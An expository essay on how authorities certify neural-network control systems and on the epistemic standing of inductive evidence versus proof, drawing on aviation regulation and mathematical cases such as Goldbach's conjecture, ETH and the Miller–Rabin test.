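# Empirical and Formal Justification for Certifying Learned Control Systems

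## What certifying a learned controller requires

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that steers a physical system such as an aircraft, a car or a robot, and whose behaviour comes from training instead of hand-written rules. If its mistakes could hurt people, an authority normally has to certify the system before it goes into use. Certification is a formal finding that a design meets the rules that apply to it. For airliners, the main authorities are the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

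An authority can base its finding on formal verification or on evidence from tests, simulation and service. Formal verification means proving, by mathematical or automated reasoning, that a model of a system meets an exact statement of what the system must do. Engineers use both, but the two are hard to compare because a proof applies to a mathematical description, while a test flight shows how one aircraft behaved on one day.

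### Plant, controller and closed loop

Take cruise control in a car. The driver sets 100 km/h. The controller compares the measured speed with the set speed and opens or closes the throttle, and the car speeds up or slows down in response. Engineers call the physical system that a controller steers the plant. The plant's output (speed) is the controller's input, and the controller's output (throttle) is the plant's input, so the two form a closed loop. If $x_t$ is the state of the plant at time $t$ and $u_t$ the command it receives, then

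$$u_t = \pi(x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t),$$

where $\pi$ is the controller, $f$ the plant, and $w_t$ whatever disturbs it, such as wind or a hill. "The car never goes more than 5 km/h over the set speed" is a claim about the whole sequence of states that $\pi$ and $f$ produce together. Nobody can read it off $\pi$ alone. A throttle rule that holds a small car steady can make a loaded van surge and sag.

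The simplest hand-written $\pi$ multiplies the speed error by a constant, $u = k(v_{\text{set}} - v)$. An engineer chose $k$ and can explain the choice. A neural network has thousands or millions of such constants, called weights, which are set by an optimisation procedure.

In supervised learning, the developers collect examples that each pair a situation $x_i$ with the right command $u_i$, perhaps from human drivers or from an older, slower algorithm. The procedure then adjusts the weights $\theta$ until the average of $\lVert \pi_\theta(x_i) - u_i \rVert^2$ is small. Reinforcement learning uses a reward function instead of correct commands. The controller acts, usually in a simulator, and the reward function scores the result. For cruise control, it might penalize speed error and jerky throttle. The procedure changes the weights to raise the expected total score.

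With supervised learning, low average error on recorded data is only weak evidence that the controller will perform well on a long drive, because a small error at one step takes the car into a state slightly unlike the examples, where the next error may be larger. Reinforcement learning does train the controller in closed loop, but with the simulator's $f$ instead of the car's. Because it selects any behaviour that scores well, it can settle on one that does so only because the simulator is wrong.

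According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, the European regulator EASA would at first accept only offline supervised learning, where training ends before the system goes into service. EASA did not extend its draft guidance to reinforcement learning until June 2026, as Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

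### Why tracing requirements to code no longer works

Aviation already has a demanding method for software, set out in the industry guideline DO-178C. Developers break each requirement down into more detailed ones and link those to the lines of code that carry them out, so a reviewer can check what any line is for. They also derive tests from the requirements and record which lines the tests execute. If no test reaches a line, either somebody forgot a test or the code does something that nobody asked for.

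This was itself a substitute for exhaustive testing. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on complying with its safety rule, notes that engineers traditionally caught design errors by testing exhaustively. It adds that for complex systems this may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. For such systems the FAA accepts development assurance, meaning planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. Confidence therefore comes from following a disciplined process, and much of that discipline depends on people being able to read each step.

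Requirements cannot be traced to trained weights because, as Bezzecchi and colleagues explain, no human can interpret the individual numbers. Coverage also fails as a measure of testing, since every input exercises all the neurons to some degree and a single test case can yield 100% coverage. The code that applies the weights is short, and a team could trace and test it with the usual methods without much trouble, but they could not trace why one weight among a million is 0.037 and not 0.041.

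A learned controller is difficult to certify because its intended behaviour exists only implicitly, in the training data, and no document specifies what the function should do between the examples or beyond them. The standards body EUROCAE instead blames randomness, attributing "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems on its page for the responsible working group, *WG-114*. This seems to be the wrong diagnosis for a network with frozen weights, which gives the same output for the same input, apart from rounding differences. Bezzecchi and colleagues also insist that the outputs are neither random nor unpredictable.

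EASA's remedy is learning assurance, which it defines much as it defines development assurance. The differences are that the errors to find and correct are those of "a data-driven learning process", and that the trained model must also generalise (perform well on inputs it did not train on) and be robust. It is still unclear whether planned work on data and training can give as much confidence as readable code did. ED-324, the joint EUROCAE and SAE standard that would specify this work in detail, is still a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

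### Specification, verification and validation

A specification is an exact statement of what a system must or must not do, against which people can judge a proof or a test. For the cruise control, it might be $v(t) \le v_{\text{set}} + 5$ at all times. No throttle controller could meet this, because on a steep enough descent the car gains speed even with the throttle shut. The specification therefore has to be limited to slopes up to a stated gradient, a stated range of speeds and loads, and paved roads. The conditions under which a system is meant to operate, and for which the authority certifies it, are its operational design domain. For a learned controller, this domain also determines what the training data have to cover.

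John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, breaks the overall goal into four claims. In Rushby (2017), *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, they run as follows:

1. The requirements, which describe only the wanted effect on the world, match what the customer intends.
2. The assumptions describe the world correctly.
3. Given the assumptions, a system that meets the specification satisfies the requirements.
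4. Given the assumptions, the implementation meets the specification.

Verification (claims 3 and 4) means checking that the system meets its specification and that the specification meets its requirements. Validation covers claims 1 and 2, and means checking that people have specified the right thing for the real world. For example, a cruise control could pass every check on its speed limit and still drive into the back of a lorry if the buyer expected it to keep its distance but nobody wrote that down.

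Verification relates documents to one another, and at least for software those documents can be formal enough for a machine to check. Validation relates a document to somebody's intentions or to the physical world. In an earlier paper, *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, Rushby (2013) described this as a split between logic and epistemology, that is, between how well we reason and how much we know. He thought the trouble lay in the second. All software-related incidents in commercial aircraft, he wrote, had begun with imperfect system-level requirements or with a mismatch between those and the software's own requirements. He was writing about hand-written code. With a learned controller, claim 4 becomes hard as well. For many tasks nobody can write a full specification, for example of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, which is often why the developers turned to training. Formal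 verification can then address only partial properties, such as the speed limit above.

A safety case combines this material into a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. The evidence may include proofs, but someone still has to argue that they are relevant to the claim.

### One in a billion

The binding American rule for large aircraft is the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect on 26 September 2024. Under this rule, each catastrophic failure condition "must be extremely improbable" and must not result from a single failure. Catastrophic means multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. In its advisory circular, the FAA quantifies "extremely improbable" as an average probability per flight hour on the order of $10^{-9}$ (one in a billion) or less.

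The number is older than the rule and rougher than it looks. In the 1960s British regulators working on Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of those came from the aircraft's systems. That gave $10^{-7}$ per hour for all system failures together. Analysing every hazard to show that the total stayed below this figure proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

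$$10^{-6} \times \tfrac{1}{10} \times \tfrac{1}{100} = 10^{-9}.$$

The one-in-a-billion figure therefore applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. The FAA adds that the figure is not an accident-rate goal, and that meeting it on paper is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

No programme of flight tests before certification could be long enough to observe so low a rate directly. Belief in the design has to carry most of the weight, and Rushby has worked out how a belief can do that. Let $p$ be the assessor's confidence that the system has no faults at all, and $q$ the chance that a faulty system fails in a given hour. The chance of failure in that hour is $q(1-p)$. If one pessimistically sets $q = 1$, then reaching $10^{-9}$ takes a confidence of $1 - 10^{-9}$ in a faultless design, which Rushby calls "completely implausible". But the FAA also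 has a definition in words: an extremely improbable failure is one that nobody expects during the total operational life of all aircraft of the type. The chance of getting through $n$ hours without failure is

$$p + (1-p)(1-q)^n,$$

and this never falls below $p$, however large $n$ grows. A confidence of 0.9 thus gives at least a 90% chance that the fleet flies out its life without such a failure. Rushby does not think this is enough by itself, since an authority that certifies ten types on those terms should expect one of them to have faults, and he looks to failure-free operation to make up the difference. A fault, in his sense, is a violation of any of the four claims. A flawless proof that the code meets its specification does not deliver $p = 0.9$ if the assumptions about the world are shaky.

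Europe has so far not allowed learned components where this target applies. EASA's initial policy excludes them from the two highest assurance levels, which cover software whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the agency's first proposed AI rules also initially limit how critical AI applications can be.

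### What a certifier can be justified in believing

On the usual philosophical account, knowledge requires truth, but a justified belief can be false. A certifier who carefully weighs good evidence and approves an aircraft with a hidden fault has a justified belief but not knowledge. Rushby accepts justified belief as the aim of assurance because, he writes, truth is "an ideal known only to the omniscient".

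Support for a belief is deductive when the truth of the premises guarantees the truth of the conclusion. It is inductive when the premises make the conclusion more credible without guaranteeing it. A proof that the speed limit holds for given equations gives deductive support, and 10,000 km of test driving without a violation gives inductive support. In safety engineering, the same words describe the direction of a search rather than the strength of support. The FAA calls an analysis "inductive" if it works upwards from each broken part to its effects, and "deductive" if it works down from an accident to its possible causes.

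Convergent evidence consists of several lines of inductive evidence that support the same claim and are at least partly independent. How much each line adds depends on how independent it is of the others. Suppose two test campaigns each give a result that is ten times more likely if the controller is safe than if it is not. If the campaigns are independent, together they multiply the odds that the controller is safe by a hundred. If both ran in the same simulator and it models tyres incorrectly, the second may add almost nothing. If the controller was also trained in that simulator, even the first is weaker evidence than it seems. The FAA treats a set of hardware failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent, and lines of evidence probably deserve the same caution.

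A defeater is a fact or doubt that, if it held, would undermine an argument's conclusion or one of its steps. A logged overspeed on a gentle slope would defeat the claim about the cruise control directly. The discovery that the speed sensor read low throughout the tests would leave the claim possibly true and remove the reason for believing it. New information of this sort can always weaken an inductive argument. It cannot make a valid deduction invalid, but it can show that a premise was false, and then the conclusion loses its support just the same. (Rushby's own standard for a safety case is that no defeater should remain that could change the verdict.)

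### Model, program and machine

Which premises are open to doubt depends on whether the conclusion is about a model, a program or a machine. The model is a mathematical description that treats the network as a function on real numbers and the car as a set of equations. The program is the code and stored weights running on a processor with finite precision. The machine is the physical car on the road, with worn tyres and a dirty sensor.

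Developers train networks on powerful computers and then convert them for small on-board ones, and the conversion can slightly alter a network's behaviour. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that engineers can check whether the installed network still matches the trained one only after integrating it into the wider system or software. There is a different kind of gap between the program and the physical machine, because analysing code cannot show, for example, whether a brake fades when hot.

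Rushby illustrates the limits of proof with the ontological argument, a medieval proof of the existence of God, which he formally verified using a proof-checking program. The deduction is correct, and most readers respond by examining the premises closely. A proof about a learned controller calls for the same scrutiny. It establishes what follows from the equations, but the belief that the equations fit the car rests on measurement. Road tests provide evidence about the car itself, but only for the cars, roads and weather that the testers happened to try. A certifier who has both kinds of evidence still has to decide how strong a belief each warrants, and whether that belief is about the model, the program or the machine that will carry people.

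## Inductive evidence for mathematical claims

Mathematicians also collect inductive evidence by computing cases, searching for counterexamples and keeping count of failed attempts to solve a problem. Sometimes a later proof or refutation shows whether the evidence supported the right conclusion, but engineers seldom get such a definitive answer about an aircraft.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics* (2009), the received view is that mathematicians establish a claim by deriving it from axioms, so inductive evidence cannot establish one. The logician Gottlob Frege held that it is in the nature of mathematics to prefer proof to inductive support wherever proof is possible. On the received view, checked cases only help people decide what to try to prove. George Pólya was the best-known advocate of using them that way, and Fallis (2002),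 in *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, quotes his warning that they "can never prove a conjectural law in the mathematical sciences". One of Pólya's own conjectures illustrates this.

### Long runs of checked cases

Count the prime factors of a number, repeats included, so that 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. The Liouville function $\lambda(n)$ is $+1$ if the count is even and $-1$ if it is odd. In 1919 Pólya conjectured that the running total

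$$L(x) = \sum_{n \le x} \lambda(n)$$

never rises above zero once $x$ is at least 2. This holds for the first 906 million values. It fails at $x = 906{,}150{,}257$.

The Mertens conjecture concerns a similar running total, $M(x)$, which leaves out every number divisible by a square larger than 1. It states that $|M(x)| < \sqrt{x}$ for all $x > 1$. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the conjecture in 1985 by showing that exceptions exist, but they did not identify one. Later computations up to $10^{16}$ found none.

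Another long run of confirming cases concerns $\pi(x)$, the number of primes up to $x$, and the usual estimate for it, $\mathrm{li}(x) = \int_0^x dt/\ln t$. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is too high by about 130. It has been too high at every $x$ checked, up to $10^{19}$, but it becomes too low near $1.4 \times 10^{316}$, according to plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, which takes both figures from published work. J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the difference between $\pi(x)$ and $\mathrm{li}(x)$ changes sign infinitely often.

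By contrast, the numerical evidence for the Riemann hypothesis was followed by a proof. The hypothesis states that the non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on one vertical line in the complex plane, and it has strong consequences for how the primes are spread out. *Levent Alpöge's AI-assisted Riemann proof claim* (2026), a news summary, reports that computers had found more than 12 trillion zeros on the line and none off it. Alpöge released a machine-checked proof on 20 November 2026, and the maintainers of the checking software certified it a day later in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

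The number of cases checked doesn't distinguish true claims from false ones. The false claim about $\mathrm{li}(x)$ had held in nearly a million times as many cases as the true claim about the zeros.

### Why the cases can mislead

All the cases anyone can check are small, and "small" has to be judged on the scale that matters for the claim. For $\mathrm{li}(x)$ that scale is known. Given the Riemann hypothesis, the gap is roughly

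$$\frac{\mathrm{li}(x)-\pi(x)}{\sqrt{x}/\ln x} \approx 1 + 2\sum_{\gamma > 0} \frac{\sin(\gamma \ln x)}{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ runs over the heights of the zeros. The 1 is a constant bias in favour of the estimate, and each zero adds a wave. The tallest wave comes from the lowest zero, at $\gamma \approx 14.13$, and has a height of only 0.14. The total therefore turns negative only when a great many waves dip together. Littlewood's proof guarantees dips whose size grows like $\ln \ln \ln x$, which is about 1.33 at $10^{19}$ and about 1.89 at $1.4 \times 10^{316}$. Measured that way, nearly three hundred extra digits are a short step, and the whole computation up to $10^{19}$ took place in one corner.

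The cases are also not a random sample. People start at 1 and work upwards, and there is no way to sample from all whole numbers with equal probability. Neighbouring cases may not be independent tests either. $L(x)$ changes by exactly 1 at each step, so if it is $-1000$, the next thousand checks must succeed. The 906 million successes for Pólya's conjecture therefore amount to far fewer independent ones. Random sampling within a finite range would have helped only modestly at best, since the first exceptions lie in a band about 338,000 wide, which a thousand random values below a billion would probably have missed.

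How strongly a run of successes supports a claim depends on how likely that run would be if the claim were false. For Pólya's conjecture, that chance was probably high, and nobody could calculate it.

Specialists did have other grounds for judging these conjectures. In 1942 A. E. Ingham showed that Pólya's conjecture and the Mertens conjecture would each force exact arithmetic relations among the heights of the zeros. Nobody had any reason to expect such relations, so both conjectures were under suspicion well before they were disproved. For the Riemann hypothesis, the other grounds were favourable. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, attributes mathematicians' confidence in it to its explanatory and unifying power as well as to the lack of counterexamples. André Weil had also proved an analogous statement for curves over finite fields in the 1940s. This convergent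 evidence seems to have deserved more weight than the trillions of zeros that had been checked.

### Goldbach's conjecture

In 1742 Christian Goldbach suggested in a letter to Leonhard Euler that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Tomás Oliveira e Silva and colleagues have confirmed this up to $4 \times 10^{18}$. The general claim remains open, and *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) still treats it as a conjecture.

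Here the small cases are probably the dangerous ones. Suppose that numbers near $N$ were prime at random, each with a chance of $1/\ln N$. An even $N$ splits into two parts in about $N/2$ ways, so the expected number of splits into two primes is about

$$\frac{N}{2(\ln N)^2}.$$

For $N = 100$ that gives 2 (the true number is 6). For $N = 4 \times 10^{18}$ it gives about $10^{15}$, and the chance of no split would be around $e^{-10^{15}}$. If chance determined whether a split exists, any exception would most likely be among the smaller numbers, which the computations have covered.

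This makes the evidence for Goldbach much better than the count alone suggests, and of a better kind than the evidence for $\mathrm{li}(x) > \pi(x)$ ever was. But the calculation assumes that the primes, which are not random, behave for this purpose as if they were at every size, and that assumption is also unproven. Easwaran notes that there is no agreed upper bound on the probability that a given number would satisfy Goldbach's conjecture if the conjecture were false.

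In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker form of Goldbach's conjecture, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破*. The theorem states that every even $N > 2$ is a sum $a + b$ with $\lambda(a) = \lambda(b) = -1$, where $\lambda$ is the Liouville function. Alexander Mangerel had shown this in 2024 only for sufficiently large $N$, and only by assuming a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis. Goldbach's conjecture implies the theorem because every prime has $\lambda = -1$, but the theorem does not establish the conjecture because composites such as 8 and 12 also have $\lambda = -1$. The result adds little inductive support for Goldbach's conjecture, since about half of all numbers have $\lambda = -1$ and the weaker statement would very likely be true even if the conjecture were false.

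### Fifty years of failed searches

Some conjectures are supported by failed searches for a counterexample. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula's variables can be set to true or false so that every clause holds, where each clause joins at most three variables or their negations with "or". With $n$ variables, trying all the assignments takes about $2^n$ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is the conjecture that, for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ time in the worst case.

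The case for it was how little progress researchers had made despite long effort. Beame (2024), in *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting*, told his students that after more than 50 years the best algorithms for such problems were still exponential in the worst case and barely improved on brute force. As of 10 August 2026, the best known running time for 3-SAT was about $1.307^n$, according to the open-problem listing *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*.

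OpenAI announced a refutation in late October. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the details in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. For $m$ clauses and any fixed clause length, the number of steps the new algorithm needs is at most a polynomial in $n+m$ multiplied by

$$2^{g(n)}, \qquad \text{where } g(n) = O\!\left(\frac{n \log\log n}{\sqrt{\log n}}\right).$$

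Dividing the exponent by $n$ leaves $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$, which tends to zero and so eventually drops below any positive constant $c$. Anthropic (2026) published its own refutation, which an internal research model had found, in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*.

Here, "eventually" means at extremely large input sizes. With logarithms to base 2 and ignoring the constant hidden in the $O$, the ratio is still 0.97 at a million variables. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out from the paper's own parameters that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. No computer could hold an input large enough to show the difference, so running the algorithm on feasible cases would have given no evidence that ETH was false.

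The failed searches were also much less independent than fifty years of them sounds. Vyas and Williams (2020), in *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, observed that all known approaches (backtracking, local search and the polynomial method) ran into the same limit as clauses got longer. People had gone on to propose a still stronger hardness hypothesis for that reason. One could equally have read the shared limit as a sign that everybody was searching in the same few places. What happened next fits that reading. Two researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Fortnow reports, and by late November there was an elementary one, which Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, describes. Proofs that people can simplify so fast were probably not out of reach for lack of effort. (It is always easier to look once somebody has shown that there is something to find,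 so this is suggestive at most.)

Researchers had used ETH as a premise for many other results, for example that finding large groups of mutually connected points in a network takes exponential time. These results lose their support, much as the cruise-control claim did when the speed sensor turned out to read low, but Fortnow points out that they do not become false.

### The Miller–Rabin primality test

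In one well-studied case, mathematicians can say exactly how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. The claim is that a given large number $n$ is prime. Write $n - 1 = 2^s d$ with $d$ odd, and pick a base $b$ at random between 1 and $n-1$. The number passes the round if

$$b^d \equiv 1 \quad\text{or}\quad b^{2^r d} \equiv -1 \pmod n \ \text{ for some } 0 \le r < s.$$

A prime $n$ passes the test with every base $b$, because modulo $n$, $b^{n-1} \equiv 1$ and the only square roots of 1 are 1 and $-1$. If $n$ fails with some base, that base is called a "witness", and $n$ is certainly composite (not prime).

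For $n = 25$, we have $n - 1 = 8 \times 3$. With base 2, the powers $2^3$, $2^6$ and $2^{12}$ leave remainders 8, 14 and 21 when divided by 25. The first is not 1 and none is 24 (which is $-1$ modulo 25), so 2 is a witness that 25 is composite. With base 7, the first two remainders are 18 and 24, so 25 passes the Miller–Rabin test. Of the 24 possible bases, 25 passes with four (1, 7, 18 and 24).

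Michael Rabin proved in 1980 that at least three quarters of the bases are witnesses for any odd composite. A composite therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/4, and passes 50 rounds with independently chosen bases with probability at most

$$4^{-50} \approx 8 \times 10^{-31}.$$

That is the probability of passing, given that the number is composite. The probability that the number is composite, given that it passed, is a different quantity, and it depends on what one believed beforehand. By Bayes' theorem,

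$$\frac{P(\text{composite} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{prime} \mid \text{pass})} \le 4^{-k}\, \frac{P(\text{composite})}{P(\text{prime})}$$

after $k$ rounds. Suppose a program draws a random odd number of 1024 binary digits. About one such number in 355 is prime, so the odds start at 354 to 1 in favour of composite. After one round the bound has only brought them down to 88 to 1, and anyone who reads "error at most 1/4" as "at least 75% likely to be prime" is badly wrong about what the bound guarantees. After 50 rounds the odds are below $3 \times 10^{-28}$. If the number came from multiplying two primes together, it is composite however many rounds it passes. Hamami, in *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*, runs the two quantities together when he puts the chance that a verdict of "prime" is correct above $1 - 4^{-k}$, though his main argument survives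 the correction.

The starting odds that a number is prime are rough, and Easwaran remarks that knowing its last digit should change them. This hardly matters, because 15 more rounds of testing make up for starting odds that were too favourable by a factor of a billion. The tester can sample at random from a finite population of bases, the rounds are independent, and a theorem limits how often a composite number passes. Goldbach's conjecture and ETH have never had a comparable test.

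Gary Miller's earlier test, from 1976, needs no randomness, but it assumed the generalised Riemann hypothesis. In a form that Eric Bach later sharpened, it checks every base up to $2(\ln n)^2$, about a million bases for a 1024-bit number. As Rubinstein explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the November proof covers the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which is the version the test needs. Passing about a million rounds with prescribed bases therefore now proves that such a number is prime, while passing 50 rounds with random bases still only makes it overwhelmingly likely.

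### Do mathematicians have good reason to refuse such evidence?

Mathematicians use numbers in encryption that have passed the random test for primality, but they don't accept the test as establishing that a number is prime. Fallis quotes the computer scientist David Harel, who was content with very likely answers for "petty, down-to-earth matters such as wealth, health, and survival" but not for mathematical truth. Certification concerns survival, so it is among the matters for which Harel accepted very likely answers.

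Don Fallis argues that no epistemic goal (a goal related to gaining truth and avoiding error) explains the refusal. He reasons that mathematicians accept long proofs, proofs with gaps and proofs that rely on computers, and that for any such goal, some of these proofs do no better than the random test. The goal can't be certainty, because the classification of the finite simple groups runs to about 10,000 pages and almost certainly contains invalid steps. It also can't be certainty provided that nobody made a mistake, because published proofs leave out steps.

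Fallis compares the random test with trial division, which means dividing $n$ by every integer from 2 up to $\sqrt{n}$. Mathematicians accept trial division as a proof, but it takes vastly more calculations than the random test, which leaves more room for mistakes. Fallis concludes that the random test can be the more reliable of the two, even though its result is only probable.

The conclusion looks right, though counting calculations isn't quite the way to get there. Let $n$ be a product of two different primes. Exactly one trial division can reveal this, and a slip in that division is enough for a false verdict, while slips in the others leave the verdict alone. In the random test, on average at least 37 of the 50 rounds would expose $n$, and errors would have to spoil all of them. The random test wins because it is redundant. (A fault in the processor's multiplication could still spoil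 every round at once.)

Mathematicians may still have a good reason for their rule. Fallis asks for a goal that separates every accepted proof from every rejected argument, but a community could reasonably adopt a blunt rule because it judges inductive evidence badly case by case. The history of ETH suggests that even specialists judge such evidence badly. The rule excludes some excellent arguments along with many poor ones. For prime numbers, little is lost, since Fallis mentions a fast deductive primality test from 2002.

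Kenny Easwaran concedes all of Fallis's points and proposes a different criterion, transferability, which requires that the steps of a proof alone can convince an expert, without trust in whoever produced it. A record of the random test lacks this property. An author could truthfully report that 25 passed with bases 7, 18 and 24, and every calculation would be correct even though 25 is $5 \times 5$. The reader also has to believe that the author chose the bases at random and didn't discard any that showed the number to be composite. The worry is practical too, since François Arnault published a 397-digit composite in 1995 that passes with every prime base below 307.

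Easwaran presents transferability as a social virtue. A mathematician working alone would not need it, since she knows how she chose her own bases. He uses it mainly to describe what mathematicians accept, and makes only a preliminary case that this is what they should accept.

An obvious reply is that the reader can rerun the test with her own random numbers in a fraction of a second. Jeffrey Jackson argued in 2009 that randomised arguments are transferable on any suitable definition. Fallis replied in 2011, in *Probabilistic Proofs and the Collective Epistemic Goals of Mathematicians*. He agreed that one has to look at the community's goals, but denied that the goals transferability serves explain a complete rejection of probabilistic proofs.

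Rerunning the test gives the reader excellent evidence, but strictly it is new evidence that she has produced herself, and it does not depend on the author's list of bases. Easwaran's distinction still holds, though it matters less when a test is so easy to repeat. In a flight-test programme, where repetition is expensive, it matters a great deal, because the authority has to know how the applicant chose the test conditions and whether the report leaves any out.

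The criterion fits recent practice less well. In 2009 Easwaran still regarded computer proofs as borderline. The Riemann proof is 17 million lines long, and no expert was convinced by going through every step, yet the community accepted it within a day because many people ran checking programs on their own machines. If that counts as not having to trust the author, it is harder to see why rerunning the random test should count for less. The remaining difference is that the checker works on the author's own text, so checking the proof requires no assumption about how the author produced it.

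Alexander Paseau holds in *Knowledge of Mathematics Without Proof* (2014) that strong enough evidence short of proof can give knowledge of a mathematical claim. The conjectures above are compatible with this view. Someone who believed the Riemann hypothesis in 2025 on good convergent evidence may have known it, while someone equally confident of ETH did not know it, because ETH was false. The conjectures show how hard it was for believers to tell whether they had knowledge or were confidently mistaken, but readers of a deductive proof with an undetected error face the same difficulty.

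Yacin Hamami denies that a probabilistic proof can give knowledge, by a comparison with lotteries:

1. Suppose that someone knows that $n$ is prime because it passed the random test.
2. She also knows the theorem that a prime has no witnesses.
3. So, by simple deduction, she knows of each untried base that it is not a witness.
4. But her evidence about an untried base is only probabilistic, like a ticket-holder's evidence that his ticket will lose.
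5. Nearly all epistemologists hold that nobody can know on such evidence alone that a ticket will lose.

The supposition must then be false. Hamami compares the situation to an urn in which either all the balls are white or more than three quarters are black. He asks whether someone who has drawn many white balls *knows* that the next ball won't be black.

Paseau dismissed the lottery comparison because a composite would almost certainly have failed the test, whereas the holder of a winning ticket would still have expected to lose. Hamami accepts this difference but replies that it concerns the claim "$n$ is prime". If an untried base is a witness, the tester has no indication of it and would believe that it is not. One can still avoid the conclusion by rejecting step 3, that is, by denying that knowledge always carries over to what one deduces from it. Hamami takes the deduction as unproblematic,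 and much of the argument's force depends on it.

Another objection is that people know many things by ordinary induction, such as that ravens are black. Hamami answers that the tester has counterevidence, since she knows in advance that the test will sometimes pass a composite number. As it stands, this answer would also imply that nobody learns anything from a long published proof, since every mathematician knows in advance that some published proofs contain errors. Most mathematicians would not accept that conclusion.

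A better answer, which Hamami also considers, comes from Martin Smith's idea of normic support. Evidence gives a claim normic support if the claim's being false, given that evidence, would be abnormal and require an explanation. If a carefully checked proof has a false conclusion, someone's mistake explains it, but when a composite number passes 50 rounds of a primality test, there may be nothing to explain beyond bad luck. This is a real difference between the two kinds of evidence, however small the probability of error gets.

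Hamami limits his conclusion to knowledge and allows that someone may justifiably believe that $n$ is prime based on the test. A certifier who aims at justified belief, as Rushby recommends, could accept Hamami's argument and still rely on test results. Smith's condition is stricter because he holds that justification also requires normic support. An authority that adopted Smith's condition could not accept a low calculated probability of failure as sufficient reason to believe a controller safe. It would also have to ask whether a failure would need explaining or would only be bad luck.

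## Proof in mathematics and what its reliability rests on

A correct proof guarantees its conclusion if the premises are true, which no number of rounds of the Miller–Rabin test can do. But mathematicians rely on readers to check whether a proof is correct, and readers make mistakes. In 2004 the mathematicians Jonathan Borwein and David Bailey made this point about Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. They wrote that perhaps 50 or 100 living people could digest the proof. They argued that if there was even a 1% chance that all of these people had overlooked the same subtle error, many computational results were more secure than the theorem.

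Hamami calls this the reliability argument in *Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematics*. The 1% has to be the chance that every reader missed the error. If 50 readers each had a 1% chance of missing it, independently, the chance that all of them did would be $10^{-100}$, far below the $4^{-50}$ that bounds the error of 50 random rounds. So the argument works only if readers tend to miss the same errors. Borwein and Bailey thought this plausible because Wiles relied on so many earlier results.

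Hamami accepts the argument but thinks it shows less than Borwein and Bailey wanted. The reliability of either method depends on how much work goes into it, and in principle more work can always increase it, since more people can read a proof and a random test can run for more rounds. Borwein and Bailey compared one of the hardest proofs in existence with very reliable computations. If they had compared Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes with a computation of moderate precision, the proof would have been more reliable.

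### Errors that readers can find and repair

Hamami's case for proof concerns what happens over time. Suppose that a claim is true and that mathematicians have a proof of it with repairable mistakes. Competent readers check it, correct what they find and check again, and after finitely many rounds they have a correct proof, which guarantees the claim. More rounds of a random test shrink the probability of error but never remove it, unless the test turns into a proof. (For Miller–Rabin, Hamami has this happen once the tester has tried every base below $n$. Slightly more than a quarter of them would do, since at least three quarters are witnesses if $n$ is composite, but for a 1024-bit number that is just as hopeless.)

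One of his examples is a formula for $\pi$:

$$\pi = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \frac{1}{16^k}\left(\frac{4}{8k+1} - \frac{2}{8k+4} - \frac{1}{8k+5} - \frac{1}{8k+6}\right).$$

The Bailey–Borwein–Plouffe formula for π was discovered using an algorithm that takes very precise decimal values of several constants and looks for whole-number combinations that come to almost exactly zero. Using more decimal places makes a coincidence less likely but cannot rule it out. The proof, which came soon after, takes a few lines of calculus, and anyone with undergraduate training can check it for mistakes.

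Hamami's evidence that real mathematicians converge in their judgments of proofs is that accepted theorems rarely go back to being conjectures. The one exception that comes to Hamami's mind is Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, where a missing subcase went unnoticed for eleven years. A referee, Nick Katz, found the gap in the first version of Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

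A weakness of Hamami's reply is that he counts people as competent only if they get the checking right after finitely many tries, so convergence follows almost by definition. The real support comes from the historical record. He also concedes that nobody can be certain when the last mistake has been removed. Somebody who believed the four-colour theorem in 1885 because of Kempe's flawed proof was part of a process that eventually produced a correct one, but she had no guarantee of that at the time. A certifier who has to sign on a particular day has no such guarantee either.

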